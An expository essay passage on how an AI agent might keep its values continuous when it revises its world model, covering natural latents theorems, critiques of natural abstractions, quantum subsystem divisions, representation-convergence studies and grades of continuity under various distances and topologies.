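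An agent's abilities, like its sensors, are a better basis than taste for choosing a class of translations, but they can change along with its world model, and the agent would then have to decide whether to use the old class or the new one. For his own catalogue, Tegmark chose the narrowest class rather than basing the choice on abilities, because allowing combinations would merge some objects that mathematicians usually regard as different, including two groups with 260 elements.

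Even in the narrowest of the four classes, "not" and "and" count as the same structure as "not" and "or", because exchanging 0 and 1 turns one pair into the other. This is harmless in a catalogue of structures, but an agent whose translation exchanged true and false would pursue the opposite of its goals. Preventing such exchanges requires holding some labels fixed. De Blanc fixed the agent's actions and observations, which is why the best translation of the corridor sent the right end to the right end.

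## Natural abstractions as a standard for comparing models

An agent translating between two models could hold concepts fixed, as well as actions and observations, if it had reason to expect the same concepts in both. The researcher John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* offers such a reason. Wentworth says abstraction usually means summarising whatever information about one part of the world is relevant far away. These summaries are often small, even though the world is very complicated. For example, a container of gas has an enormous number of molecules, but someone across the room feels little of it except its warmth. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are summaries of this kind, and a wide range of minds would arrive at roughly the same ones. *A visual guide to natural latents* appeals to the intuition that anyone who saw a mixed pile of tulips and sunflowers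 would recognise two kinds of thing, even with little knowledge of botany.

If the hypothesis is true, an agent could compare two world models by finding the concepts they share and then checking how each model uses them to describe the world. Nobody would have to choose the vocabulary. The agent also wouldn't need to know which properties are natural in the metaphysical sense, since it could test statistically whether a concept is a good summary.

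### When one model's concept must appear in another

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) formalises part of the hypothesis as theorems. Two agents, Alice and Bob, assign the same probabilities to two observables $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as the detailed states of two distant chunks of a gas, but may explain them with different latent variables. The theorems give conditions under which Alice can be sure that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's is.

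The answer uses the entropy $H(A)$, which is the average number of bits needed to report the value of $A$ with the best possible code. The conditional entropy $H(A \mid B)$ is the average number still needed by someone who knows $B$, and it is zero exactly when $B$ determines $A$.

A latent variable *mediates* between $X_1$ and $X_2$ if they are independent given its value. It is *redundant* if $X_1$ and $X_2$ each determine it alone. A natural latent meets both conditions. The temperature of a gas comes close, because we can estimate it accurately from either of two distant chunks of the gas, and the chunks are almost independent given the temperature. Each condition is easy to meet without the other. $X_1$ itself is a mediator, since once we know $X_1$, $X_2$ gives no further information about it, and a constant is redundant because we know its value without observing either variable.

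Wentworth and Lorell's first theorem is that any mediator $M$ determines any redundant variable $R$. To see why, suppose we compute $R$ once from $X_1$ and once from $X_2$. Given $M$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, so the two results are independent too. But the results always agree, and independent results can always agree only if there is no uncertainty about them. The value of $M$ must therefore fix $R$.

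A natural latent therefore contains the least information of any mediator and the most information of any redundant variable. If Alice and Bob both have natural latents for the same observables, each latent determines the other, so the two differ only in the names of their values.

The second theorem guarantees translation when Alice's latent is natural and Bob's mediates, because hers is then a function of his. Conversely, the guarantee has to cover the cases where Bob's latent is $X_1$ itself or $X_2$ itself, so Alice's latent must be a function of each observable alone, which is the redundancy condition. Natural latents are therefore the only mediators with this guarantee.

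Bob could also be Alice after a scientific revolution. An agent that defined its values over natural latents could be sure of finding those latents again in a future theory it can't yet imagine, as long as the new theory makes the same predictions about the two observables and explains all the dependence between them.

The conditions rarely hold exactly, so the theorems also cover approximations. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information, in bits, that $X_1$ and $X_2$ still give about each other once we know $M$. Let $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_2$ be the entropies $H(R \mid X_1)$ and $H(R \mid X_2)$. Then, writing $I$ for the information that one variable gives about another,

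$$H(R \mid M) \;\le\; I(R; X_1 \mid M) + \varepsilon_1 \;\le\; \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2.$$

The first step holds because at most $\varepsilon_1$ bits of $R$ remain unknown given $X_1$. The second holds because the information in $X_1$ about $R$ is at most its information about $X_2$ plus the $\varepsilon_2$ bits of $R$ that can remain unknown given $X_2$. If both redundancy errors are at most $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$, the bound is $\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$.

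Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median result, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often. She then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, because the flips are independent given the bias. The first median is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same majority unless the coin is close to fair. On average, someone who sees only the second batch has 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first median.

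The theorem therefore guarantees that the bias determines the median to within 2 × 0.058, or about 0.12 bits. But the first batch determines its own median exactly, so one of the two redundancy errors is zero, and the bound improves to 0.058 bits. A direct calculation gives about 0.04 bits, so the looser bound is about three times the actual value. The bounds get worse as the number of observables grows, and Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping them, for example by treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two observables of 500 rolls each.

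### A distance between latents

Conditional entropy also provides a distance between two latent variables:

$$d(A, B) = H(A \mid B) + H(B \mid A).$$

The distance is symmetric, and it obeys the triangle inequality because someone who knows $C$ can find $B$ first and then use $B$ to find $A$. It is zero exactly when each variable determines the other, so renaming a variable's values doesn't change it. The distance between two exact natural latents for the same observables is always zero. If both are approximate, the distance is at most $2\varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 4\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$.

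Suppose the eight weather states are equally likely. The pair "heat and rain" is at distance zero from the pair "heat and minnesotan", because each pair determines the other. "Rain" and "minnesotan" alone are 2 bits apart, because neither gives any information about the other. A variable that is 1 on rainy days is at distance zero from one that is 1 on dry days. Ignoring this kind of reversal was a defect when information distance was applied to strings of digits, because it could not distinguish a rewritten forecast from a reversed one. Here the agent knows how both variables relate to the same observables, so it can see that the 1s have changed meaning and adjust its preferences.

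The formula requires a joint distribution for $A$ and $B$, which exists if both are computed from the same observables, but not if each agent's latent includes its own randomness. Earlier versions of the theory allowed such *stochastic* latents. Alice and Bob could each attach a private coin toss to their concept of temperature. If the tosses were independent, the two concepts would be at least 2 bits apart even if Alice and Bob agreed about the gas. In the post that introduced *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell say they switched to deterministic latents because the guarantees for stochastic ones were much less satisfying.

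They still want to show that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, there is a deterministic one almost as good. In 2025 they published a proof of a step towards this result, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood showed that it was wrong. Lorell then proved a similar result that measures errors by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood says he and Gillen are still trying to prove the full claim. The two translation theorems don't depend on this claim, because they assume deterministic redundancy.

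Entropy distance gives little weight to rare events, which is a drawback for an agent with values. A variable that shows whether a one-in-a-million disaster is happening has an entropy of about 0.00002 bits. If an agent lost this concept, its world model would move by only that much, even if avoiding the disaster was the agent's main goal.

### Splitting the observables another way

The theorems assume that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Suppose both observables always equal the same fair bit. That bit is a natural latent, because each observable reveals it and nothing else connects them. The pair can be reversibly recoded as the first bit and the *exclusive or* of the two, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. Since the two bits never differ, the second entry is always 0. A natural latent must be recoverable from each entry alone, so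 the new one is constant and carries no information. The two natural latents are therefore 1 bit apart, although the recoding changed nothing in the world.

If the observables are two identical million-bit files, the same recoding destroys a natural latent of a million bits. The reverse recoding can create a natural latent where there was none, by turning a fair bit and a constant into two copies of the bit.

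This is Miller's recoding in another form, because a day is "minnesotan" if it is either hot and rainy or cold and dry. In a valley where every hot day is rainy and every cold day is dry, the usual vocabulary gives heat and rain a shared natural latent, which we might call the season. In Miller's vocabulary, every day in the valley is minnesotan, so heat and "minnesotan" share no information.

Some audio formats also use such recodings. They store a stereo recording as the left channel and the difference between left and right, because the difference usually takes less space than the right channel. An agent that observed those two streams could find different natural latents from an agent that observed the left and right channels.

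However, recoding each observable separately has no effect on natural latents, even if the recoding is contrived. A function of $X_1$ is still a function of $X_1$ after we rename its values, and independence is also preserved. This covers a large class of recodings, but not those that mix the observables. Halpern and Koller's procedure with independent components was invariant in the same way.

*Abstractions are not Natural* disputes the hypothesis and makes many of the same points as an earlier essay that called natural abstractions observer-dependent. The theorems show one source of this dependence. Two minds that divide their observations differently can both apply the definition correctly and find different concepts.

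### Whether physics supplies the split

The natural reply is that some divisions correspond to places and times. Two microphones are in different positions, while the difference between their signals exists only where someone has brought the signals together. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture their observables as separated in space or time, although their proofs don't require it. If physics favours this kind of division, an agent can use it without choosing arbitrarily.

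Quantum mechanics makes the question precise. The state of a system is a vector in an abstract space called a Hilbert space, and an operator called the Hamiltonian determines how it changes. Neither the space nor the Hamiltonian comes with a division into parts, and one can factor the same space into subsystems in infinitely many ways. Without specified coordinates, Hamiltonians differ only in their *spectrum*, the list of the system's possible energies.

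Cotler, Penington and Ranard (2017), in *Locality from the Spectrum*, asked whether the spectrum alone determines a division into subsystems in which the Hamiltonian is local, meaning that only small groups of them interact directly. Most Hamiltonians have no such division. Ten two-level systems have 1,024 energies, but a Hamiltonian that involves only single systems and pairs has 436 adjustable coefficients, too few to produce most lists of 1,024 numbers. Cotler and colleagues argued that when a local division does exist, it is almost always unique.

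Their proof needs an example of a local Hamiltonian with a unique local division. They found one numerically for short chains where only neighbours interact and every link is the same, and conjectured that examples exist for systems of every finite size. The results cover only finite systems.

The best-known exception is the Ising model, a chain of two-level systems that each interact with their neighbours. We can describe it by the state of each system or by variables that include whether neighbouring systems agree, and the Hamiltonian is local in both descriptions. Recording whether neighbours agree is the same exclusive-or recoding that caused the problem earlier, so locality doesn't rule out that recoding in this model.

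Carroll and Singh (2020), in *Quantum Mereology*, proposed choosing the division under which part of the system behaves most classically. They look for a division into system and environment in which the two become entangled slowly and the system's position stays well defined. For each candidate, they compute one entropy for the growth of entanglement and another for the spread in position, and choose the division whose larger entropy is smallest. They fix the sizes of the two parts in advance, and they too find that a typical Hamiltonian has no suitable division. Their criterion is usefulness for a classical description, which seems reasonable for agents that store records and make plans, since both require parts of the world that change predictably.

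In *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (2024), the physicist Cristi Stoica objects to the word "unique", arguing that any method that uses only the spectrum yields infinitely many divisions to choose from. Some transformations of the Hilbert space leave the Hamiltonian unchanged, and each turns one local division into another with exactly the same relation to the Hamiltonian. Cotler and colleagues count such divisions as equivalent, so the dispute is more about whether their theorem identifies actual things in the world than about the theorem itself.

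Using the current state as well as the Hamiltonian might help, and *Wave packets from the spectrum* (2026) recommends this because entanglement depends on the state. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that the passage of time is a transformation that leaves the Hamiltonian unchanged. It carries the world's state in the age of the dinosaurs to its state today. Any description built only from the Hamiltonian and the state must therefore be the same for both times, so it can't describe change. This resembles the permutation argument, in which a rule that treated all models alike could not determine which were close.

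Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio constructed a unique division from the Hamiltonian and the state. In reply, Stoica objects that they made it unique by fixing infinitely many numbers that describe the entanglement, which he compares to "deriving" the electron's mass by entering its value by hand.

An agent comparing two world models can usually avoid this problem by dividing its observations by place and time, because it has sensors and can find out where they are. The division then depends on which measurements happen where, which is a fact about the agent and its surroundings. But this approach fails if the new model has no space in its basic vocabulary and someone still has to work out what corresponds to a place. Even if the model includes space, we can draw the boundaries between chunks in many ways. Two halves of a room and two neighbouring cells in a leaf may have quite different natural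 latents.

### When nothing is exactly shared

For many pairs of observables, no natural latent exists. Wentworth and Lorell show that an exact natural latent exists only if some function of $X_1$ always equals some function of $X_2$, and the observables are independent given that shared value. According to *Two classical answers to what do two variables share*, typical probability distributions fail this test, as do all normal distributions except degenerate ones. For example, suppose the temperatures in two towns follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.9. Each temperature gives about 1.2 bits of information about the other, but no variable that can be computed from each temperature alone explains this dependence.

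The essay relates the two conditions to older measures of what variables have in common. The Gács–Körner common information is the largest amount of information that can be determined from either observable alone. Wyner's common information is the smallest amount that a mediator can carry. *Approximate natural latents have exact prices* explains that an exact natural latent exists only when the two measures are equal, and that one per cent of noise is enough to make them differ. In its example, Alice and Bob watch a room through cameras in opposite corners, and the intended natural latent is what the room contains.

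If we take two copies of a fair bit and flip the second copy one time in a hundred, the Gács–Körner measure drops from 1 bit to zero, because no non-constant function of the first bit always equals a function of the second. Wyner's measure only drops to about 0.99 bits. Approximate natural latents also change little. The first bit still mediates exactly, and the second bit leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The second bit would be an equally good latent, and the entropy distance between the two is about 0.16 bits. More generally, a lemma in Harwood's notes shows that if a latent is a function of $X$ and $Y$ together, its redundancy errors are at most $H(Y \mid X)$ and $H(X \mid Y)$.

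A natural latent may also not be much of an abstraction. The natural latent of two identical files is the entire file, which summarises nothing. Chan, Lang and Jenner, in *Natural Abstractions*, criticised an earlier stage of the research for lacking theoretical support for several key claims. Wentworth largely agreed. He had assumed that constraints linking distant parts of the world would be low-dimensional in practice, and he conceded that this is arguably not true in general. Another criticism was that the results left out how a mind encodes its abstractions. The 2025 theorems still leave this out. This is an advantage for a distance that should ignore encodings, but it doesn't help a programmer who has to find "temperature" inside a trained network.

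Some things that people value aren't natural latents of anything they can observe. A commenter on *Natural Latents* pointed out that humans often care about things that typical sensor readings don't come close to determining. The fate of the colonists who travel beyond the reach of any signal is an extreme case. Their fate is not redundant, so the theorems don't guarantee that a concept of it will survive a change of theory.

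### When predictions only nearly agree

The theorems also assume that Alice and Bob make identical predictions about the observables. This is a serious limitation for an agent in an ontological crisis, which has usually adopted its new model because the old one made a wrong prediction. Wentworth and Lorell had already shown, with a counterexample in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, that nearly identical predictions need not lead to nearly identical natural latents.

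Alice and Bob model a cable that carries a random million-bit message. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is almost certain that it is random and unrelated to the input. Each gives the other's view a probability of $2^{-50}$, so the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions is about 50 bits in either direction. Alice's natural latent is the whole message and Bob's carries no information, and each meets the conditions for a natural latent to within about a billionth of a bit. The entropy distance between the two latents is a million bits.

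This is less damaging than it sounds, because 50 bits is small only compared with a million. Alice and Bob expect very different things from the cable, so the total variation between their predictions is almost 1, its maximum. A commenter on the post compared the case to a short paper that decides between two theories of the brain, after which researchers may justifiably have to reorganise their concepts completely.

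A milder version is more troubling because it shows that a very small change in predictions can spoil a natural latent that carries a lot of information. Suppose Alice is at first certain that the cable works, then assigns a probability of one in a thousand to its being broken. Her predictions change by only about 0.001 in total variation. But someone who sees only the output is now missing about 1,000 bits of the message on average, so the message is no longer close to redundant.

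Another commenter suggested that a sensible agent would keep one set of concepts for a working cable and another for a broken one, and assign probabilities to the two cases. This seems right, and it resembles how people handle competing theories. But someone then has to divide the agent's beliefs into hypotheses before looking for natural latents.

Wentworth and Lorell later proved a partial result for a kind of stochastic latent built by redrawing each observable at random given the others. If two agents' predictions are close, these latents carry similar information about the observables, although the bound gets worse as the number of observables increases. In the discussion of the 2025 paper, one of its authors confirmed that the translation theorems still have no version for approximately equal predictions. *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* extends the work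 to weighted averages of several models. If a latent stays approximately natural when the weights change, it is approximately natural in every model. For example, if "market conditions" passes this test for a weighted average of models of share prices, then each of those models accounts for market conditions.

### What trained networks have in common

Whether different minds converge on the same concepts is partly an empirical question. Wentworth and Lorell mention that children can learn a new word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have singled out most of the possible meanings before they hear it. They also cite the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) summarises it as the claim that neural networks' representations become more alike as the networks grow and improve, even when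 some learn from images and others from text, because they all approach the statistical structure of the world. Huh's team supported this with similarity scores that rose with the networks' ability.

In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that part of the rise in similarity scores was an artefact of network size. Several common scores are above zero even for unrelated representations, and they increase with the number of dimensions in a network. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to get a high score by luck.

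To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeated the whole comparison many times, each time shuffling which image went with which text. They counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled results. They tested 204 pairings of a vision network with a language model on 1,024 image-text pairs.

| Score | Correlation with ability before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
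| Linear CKA, which compares the similarities among all inputs | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation onto the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The score for shared nearest neighbours counts how many of the ten inputs closest to a given input are the same in both networks. Chance would give an overlap of about 1 per cent. Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks are becoming more similar in which inputs are neighbours, but not in the distances between them. They named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

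You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, objected that this comparison changed two things at once. The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while the other scores are global and depend on them. They added a global score that also ignores exact distances. For each network, they joined all 1,024 inputs into the tree with the smallest total length, then counted the links shared by the trees of each pair of networks. After the same correction for chance, all 204 pairings still agreed significantly on both scores, so the agreement extends beyond close neighbours. Agreement on both scores generally increased with the networks' capacity.

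You et al. then gave each shared link less credit the more the two networks disagreed about its length. At the loosest setting, a link lost about 63 per cent of its credit if one length was 2.7 times the other, and the neighbour score kept 85.6 per cent of its original value. The score kept 39.2 per cent when a mismatch of about 10 per cent was enough to lose a link the same share of credit, and 5.8 per cent when a mismatch of about 1 per cent was enough. The figures for trees were similar. The increase with capacity flattened as the requirement became stricter.

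The last figure is less dramatic than it looks, because few people would expect distances in separately trained networks to match to within 1 per cent. All three figures are roughly what we would see if the lengths of shared links typically differed by 15 to 20 per cent, so the distances match loosely. The flattening matters more, because it suggests that more capable networks are not converging on one exact set of distances.

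These results fit the idea of shared concepts better than that of a shared metric. Two networks that place tulips near other tulips may still differ in how far they place tulips from sunflowers. Shared neighbours also don't show what the theorems would need, which is that the networks contain a variable that mediates between two parts of the world and can be read off from each.

Comparisons between language models need even more caution. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) examined models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained models, with random parameters, had more similar representations than trained ones. Among the trained models, the similarity was concentrated in the layers that process the input and was strongest on hard problems, where their reasoning failed. Much of the similarity therefore seems to come from the models' common design. Shuffling the inputs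 can't correct for this, because even untrained networks may respond similarly to the same sentence. Comparisons between vision and language networks are less open to this objection, since one network's input is an image and the other's is text.

Even there, the networks learn from photographs people chose to take and sentences people chose to write. Their agreement could reflect human concepts already present in the data, so it is weak evidence about minds with other senses or interests. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly objects to inferring a single underlying reality from convergence among networks. It objects less to the weaker claim that the networks may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations.

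Most of this evidence also comes from networks that represent fixed images, videos or texts. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) notes that researchers have hardly examined whether the hypothesis holds for models that predict the effects of actions, which are the models an agent would use to decide what to do.

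## How much of a distance the continuity of values requires

Two networks can represent the same inputs as neighbours but place them at different distances from each other. Whether an agent needs to know only which inputs are neighbours depends on what it means for values to "change little". Mathematicians distinguish several grades of continuity, and the weaker ones require much less structure than a metric.

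### Three grades of continuity

Let $V$ give each world model a number, such as how good the world would be if the model were true. $V$ is *continuous* at a model $x$ if, for every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a $\delta > 0$ such that $V(y)$ is within $\varepsilon$ of $V(x)$ whenever $D(x, y) < \delta$. The size of $\delta$ may depend on $x$. $V$ is *uniformly continuous* if, for each tolerance, a single $\delta$ works for every model. It has a *Lipschitz bound* if some constant $L$ satisfies

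$$|V(x) - V(y)| \le L \cdot D(x, y)$$

for every pair of models. The smallest such $L$ is the Lipschitz constant. A Lipschitz bound implies uniform continuity, and uniform continuity implies continuity.

The temperature models show how recoding affects continuity, uniform continuity and Lipschitz continuity. Suppose a farmer's losses equal the variance. If the forecaster measures distance by subtracting variances, the losses have Lipschitz constant 1. Now suppose the forecaster switches to standard deviations and subtracts those, instead of rewriting the old distance in the new terms, which would preserve all three properties. A step from 1,000 to 1,000.001 changes the losses by about 2, and a step of the same size higher up changes them by more. No single $\delta$ works everywhere, so the losses are continuous but not uniformly continuous. If the standard deviation can't exceed 10, the losses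 are Lipschitz again, with constant 20.

A second farmer's losses equal the standard deviation. If distance is instead the difference in variance, a step in variance from 0 to 0.0001 changes these losses by 0.01, which is 100 times the distance. A step from 0 to 0.000001 changes them by 0.001, which is 1,000 times the distance. This ratio grows without limit as the step from 0 shrinks, so the losses have no Lipschitz bound, even if the variance can't exceed 100. They are still uniformly continuous.

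Every continuous $V$ stays continuous if the recoding and its inverse are both continuous. Such a recoding preserves the topology, which determines which sequences converge but not how far apart points are. Preserving uniform continuity usually requires more than this, except on a *compact* space, where every infinite sequence of points has a subsequence that converges to a point of the space. By the Heine–Cantor theorem, every continuous function on a compact space is uniformly continuous, so there the topology is enough. The standard deviations from 0 to 10 form a compact space, but the full range does not, because the sequence 1, 2, 3 and so on has no convergent subsequence. Every Lipschitz $V$ stays Lipschitz only if the recoding changes distances by at most a fixed factor in either direction, and the Lipschitz constants all stay the same only if it changes no distance at all.

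If an agent has only finitely many models to choose from, every $V$ is continuous, whichever distance is used. On the eight weather states, for example, all 840 versions of Tichý's distance give the same topology, because a sequence of states converges only if it eventually stops changing. Every $V$ also has some Lipschitz bound, so only the size of the constant can distinguish values that change gradually from those that change abruptly, and the constant depends on the encoding.

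### Moving an observation to the front

With infinitely many models, requiring values to be continuous can rule out some values. Suppose a world model is a forecast for every day of an endless future, written as an infinite sequence with 1 for rain and 0 for dry weather. Let the distance between two different forecasts be $2^{-n}$, where $n$ is the first day on which they differ. The space of forecasts is compact under this distance.

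An agent that cares only about rain on day $k$ gives a forecast the value 1 if it predicts rain on that day and 0 otherwise. Two forecasts that disagree about day $k$ first differ on that day or earlier, so they are at least $2^{-k}$ apart. The Lipschitz constant is therefore $2^k$, which for day 20 is 1,048,576. If the agent lists day 20 first and recomputes the distances, the constant becomes 2, although neither its forecasts nor its values have changed.

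Other recodings remove the Lipschitz bound altogether. Suppose the agent likes rain and counts each day half as much as the day before, so that $V(x) = \sum_i 2^{-i} x_i$, with Lipschitz constant 2. It then recodes its forecasts by swapping the 10th entry with the 20th, the 100th with the 200th, the 1,000th with the 2,000th, and so on. Two forecasts that disagree only about day 100 now first differ at the 200th entry. Their distance is $2^{-200}$ but their values differ by $2^{-100}$, a ratio of $2^{100}$. The next pair of swapped entries gives a ratio of $2^{1000}$, and the ratios keep growing, so no constant is large enough. $V$ is still continuous, because each new entry depends on a single old one, and it is uniformly continuous because the space is compact.

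Some recodings that caused problems for earlier distances do not change this one. The first day of difference stays the same if we exchange 0 and 1 on chosen days, as "grue" does, or if we replace each day's weather after the first with "same as yesterday" or "different from yesterday". More generally, the distance is unchanged by any recoding in which, for every $n$, the first $n$ old entries determine the first $n$ new ones and vice versa. It depends on the order of the entries. If they follow the order in which the agent will make its observations, that order is at least a fact about the agent.

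The topology of these sequences also has a meaning that doesn't involve distance. A set of models is *open* if, for each of its members, it also contains every model close enough to that member. *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) explains that the open sets are exactly the hypotheses that a finite run of observations would verify if they were true. "It will rain some day" is open because the first rainy day would verify it, but "It will never rain" is not, because no finite dry spell is enough. Similarly, $V$ is continuous if a long enough initial stretch of a forecast always determines the value of $V$ to within any chosen tolerance.

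Requiring continuity rules out some values that people hold. Let 1 now mean that humanity has died out. The forecasts of extinction in year 1,000, year 1,000,000 and so on converge to the forecast that humanity never dies out. Someone who gives permanent survival a value of 1 and extinction at any date a value of 0 therefore has discontinuous values. One could fairly take this as an objection to requiring continuity rather than to the values.

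### Distances with a smallest step

The information distance between two strings is the length of the shortest program that translates each into the other. Different strings are always at least a fixed distance apart ($c$ in Hutter's version), so every $V$ is continuous, and even uniformly continuous. If values lie between 0 and 1, every $V$ also has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1/c$.

Changing the reference machine can change the Lipschitz constant considerably. If different models are always at least one bit apart and the two machines' distances differ by at most 500 bits, then a distance $d$ on the first machine is at most $d + 500$ on the second, which is at most $501d$. The Lipschitz constant can therefore grow or shrink by a factor of up to 501.

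What two machines reliably agree about is the shape of the space seen from far away. Mathematicians call a map between spaces a *quasi-isometry* if it preserves distances up to a fixed factor and a fixed constant, and if every point of the second space lies within a fixed distance of the map's image. The whole numbers and the full number line are quasi-isometric, because the gaps between whole numbers don't matter at a large scale. Any bounded space is quasi-isometric to a single point. A quasi-isometry preserves bounds of the form

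$$|V(x) - V(y)| \le L \cdot D(x, y) + C,$$

though $L$ and $C$ may change. Such a bound limits what an enormous revision can do to an agent's values, but allows the smallest revision to move them by as much as $C$. It leaves out the small revisions that the demand was about.

Information distance also differs from distance in ordinary space at large scales. If two points in ordinary space are $2s$ apart, only one point is $s$ from both. Hou (2026), in *Complete bipartite embeddings, lattice non-embeddability, and non-Euclidean powers of information distance*, proved that two strings about $2s$ apart can have any finite number of such halfway strings, all about $2s$ from one another. The errors in these distances stay below a limit that does not grow with $s$. An agent halfway through a large revision could therefore hold any of many models that are about as far from one another as its original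 model is from its final one.

### Different topologies for the same models

The continuity of values requires only a topology, but spaces of probabilistic models have several, and the same values can be continuous in one and discontinuous in another. Needing only a topology therefore helps less than it would if each space had just one.

Suppose each model describes an endless series of tosses of one coin. A sequence of models converges *weakly* to a limit if, for every event decided by finitely many tosses, the event's probability converges to its probability under the limit. As $e$ shrinks to zero, coins with bias $1/2 + e$ converge weakly to the fair coin. They do not converge in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to the same event. The table gives approximate total variation distances from the fair coin.

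| Number of tosses | Bias 0.51 | Bias 0.501 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.008 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| 1,000,000 | more than 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Endless | 1 | 1 |

The distance approaches zero as $e$ does for any fixed number of tosses, but for an infinite sequence of tosses it is 1 whenever $e$ is above zero, because the long-run share of heads identifies the coin with certainty.

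Suppose an agent wants heads to make up more than half of the tosses in the long run. This has probability 0 for the fair coin and 1 for every coin with $e$ above zero. The agent's values are therefore discontinuous at the fair coin in the weak topology, but in total variation they have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The stricter standard of closeness makes continuity a weaker demand on values, because fewer sequences converge and values have to be continuous only along those that do.

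Ornstein's d-bar distance provides a third topology. It pairs the two processes in whatever stationary way makes them agree most often, and measures the probability that they still disagree on a given toss. The coin with bias $1/2 + e$ is at d-bar distance $e$ from the fair coin, so these coins converge to it as $e$ shrinks. A process that tosses a fair coin $N$ times and then repeats those results forever converges weakly to endless fair tosses as $N$ grows, because the first $N$ results have the same distribution in both. But its d-bar distance from them stays at 1/2, because a series of fair tosses agrees with any repeating pattern only half the time in the long run.

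*Unveiling universality, encloseness, and orthogonality in dynamics* (2026) notes that the d-bar topology is strictly stronger than the weak one and is not compact, so an agent that adopts it can't rely on the Heine–Cantor theorem. The d-bar topology is also not separable, which means that no countable set of models comes arbitrarily close to all the others. An agent that writes its models as finite strings has only countably many.

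Genin and Kelly offer a reason to prefer the weak topology. They call a hypothesis statistically verifiable if, for every limit on the chance of error, some method stays within that limit and, when the hypothesis is true, becomes ever more likely to accept it as the sample grows. For example, "the coin favours heads" is verifiable, but "the coin is exactly fair" is not, because no sample can rule out a sufficiently small bias. They proved that, under mild conditions on the observations, the weak topology is the only one whose open sets are exactly the verifiable hypotheses. *Topological Criteria for Hypothesis Testing with Finite-Precision Measurements* (2026) uses the same topology to determine which hypotheses an agent can test with instruments of limited precision.

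Genin and Kelly's result concerns repeated independent samples, but an agent usually has one long record of its own history. *Asymptotic nonparametric statistical analysis of stationary time series* (2019) gives a similar result for such records. No method can estimate the d-bar distance for all stationary ergodic processes, meaning those whose statistics stay the same over time and show up in full in a single long record. An agent that adopted d-bar might therefore be unable to tell from its data how large a revision had been. A weaker measure, the distributional distance, can be estimated for all these processes.

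These results single out a topology without preferring any vocabulary, which no metric so far has done, but they still start from the observations. The weak topology stays the same under a change of temperature scale that is continuous in both directions, but, unlike total variation, it can be changed by an arbitrary reshuffling of temperatures.

The topology that suits what an agent can learn may not suit what it wants to achieve. Kara and Yüksel (2018), in *Robustness to incorrect system models in stochastic control*, asked whether an agent's lowest expected cost changes continuously with its model. In their counterexample, a system has a position between −1 and 1. At each step, it jumps from either end to −1 or 1 with equal probability. From anywhere else, it goes to 0 and stays there. In an altered model, each jump stops $1/n$ short of the end, so the next step takes the system to 0,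 where it stays.

The agent knows that the system starts at 1, but its later observations are useless. Its loss at each step is the square of the error in its guess about the position, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before. Its best guess after the start is always 0. Its total loss is 9 in the original model but approaches 0.9 in the altered model as $n$ grows, even though the altered model's one-step predictions converge weakly to those of the original.

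Kara and Yüksel proved that continuity returns under further conditions, such as requiring the predictions to vary continuously with the position. They also found a Lipschitz bound that uses the total variation between one-step predictions. If these differ by at most $\tau$ for every state and action, the predictions for $k$ steps ahead differ by at most $k\tau$. When costs per step lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts $\beta$ times as much as the one before, the lowest expected cost changes by at most

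$$\frac{2\beta}{(1 - \beta)^2}\,\tau.$$

The factor is 180 for $\beta = 0.9$ and 19,800 for $\beta = 0.99$, so the guarantee is much looser for patient agents. The difference $\tau$ also has to shrink uniformly over all states and actions. As *Partially Observed Optimal Stochastic Control* (2024) summarises, the lowest cost can still change discontinuously if the predictions converge only for each state and action separately. The bound is uninformative in the counterexample, because the total variation distance between a jump that stops just short of the end and one that reaches it is the maximum possible.

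### Nearness through actions

An agent could instead count two states as near if its actions can easily turn one into the other. Suppose it believes a corridor has four places, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3, and then learns that each place consists of 100 smaller ones. If every small place inherits the value of the old place containing it, the value stays flat across 100 small places and then jumps by 1. A steady ramp from 0 to 3 rises by only about 0.0075 per step and seems closer to what the agent wanted.

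The ramp is no more continuous than the staircase, because the corridor has finitely many places. The ramp does have a smaller Lipschitz constant, 0.0075 compared with 1, but calculating these constants requires counting the steps between places. de Blanc's translation could also produce something like the ramp, since it can divide a new place between two old ones.

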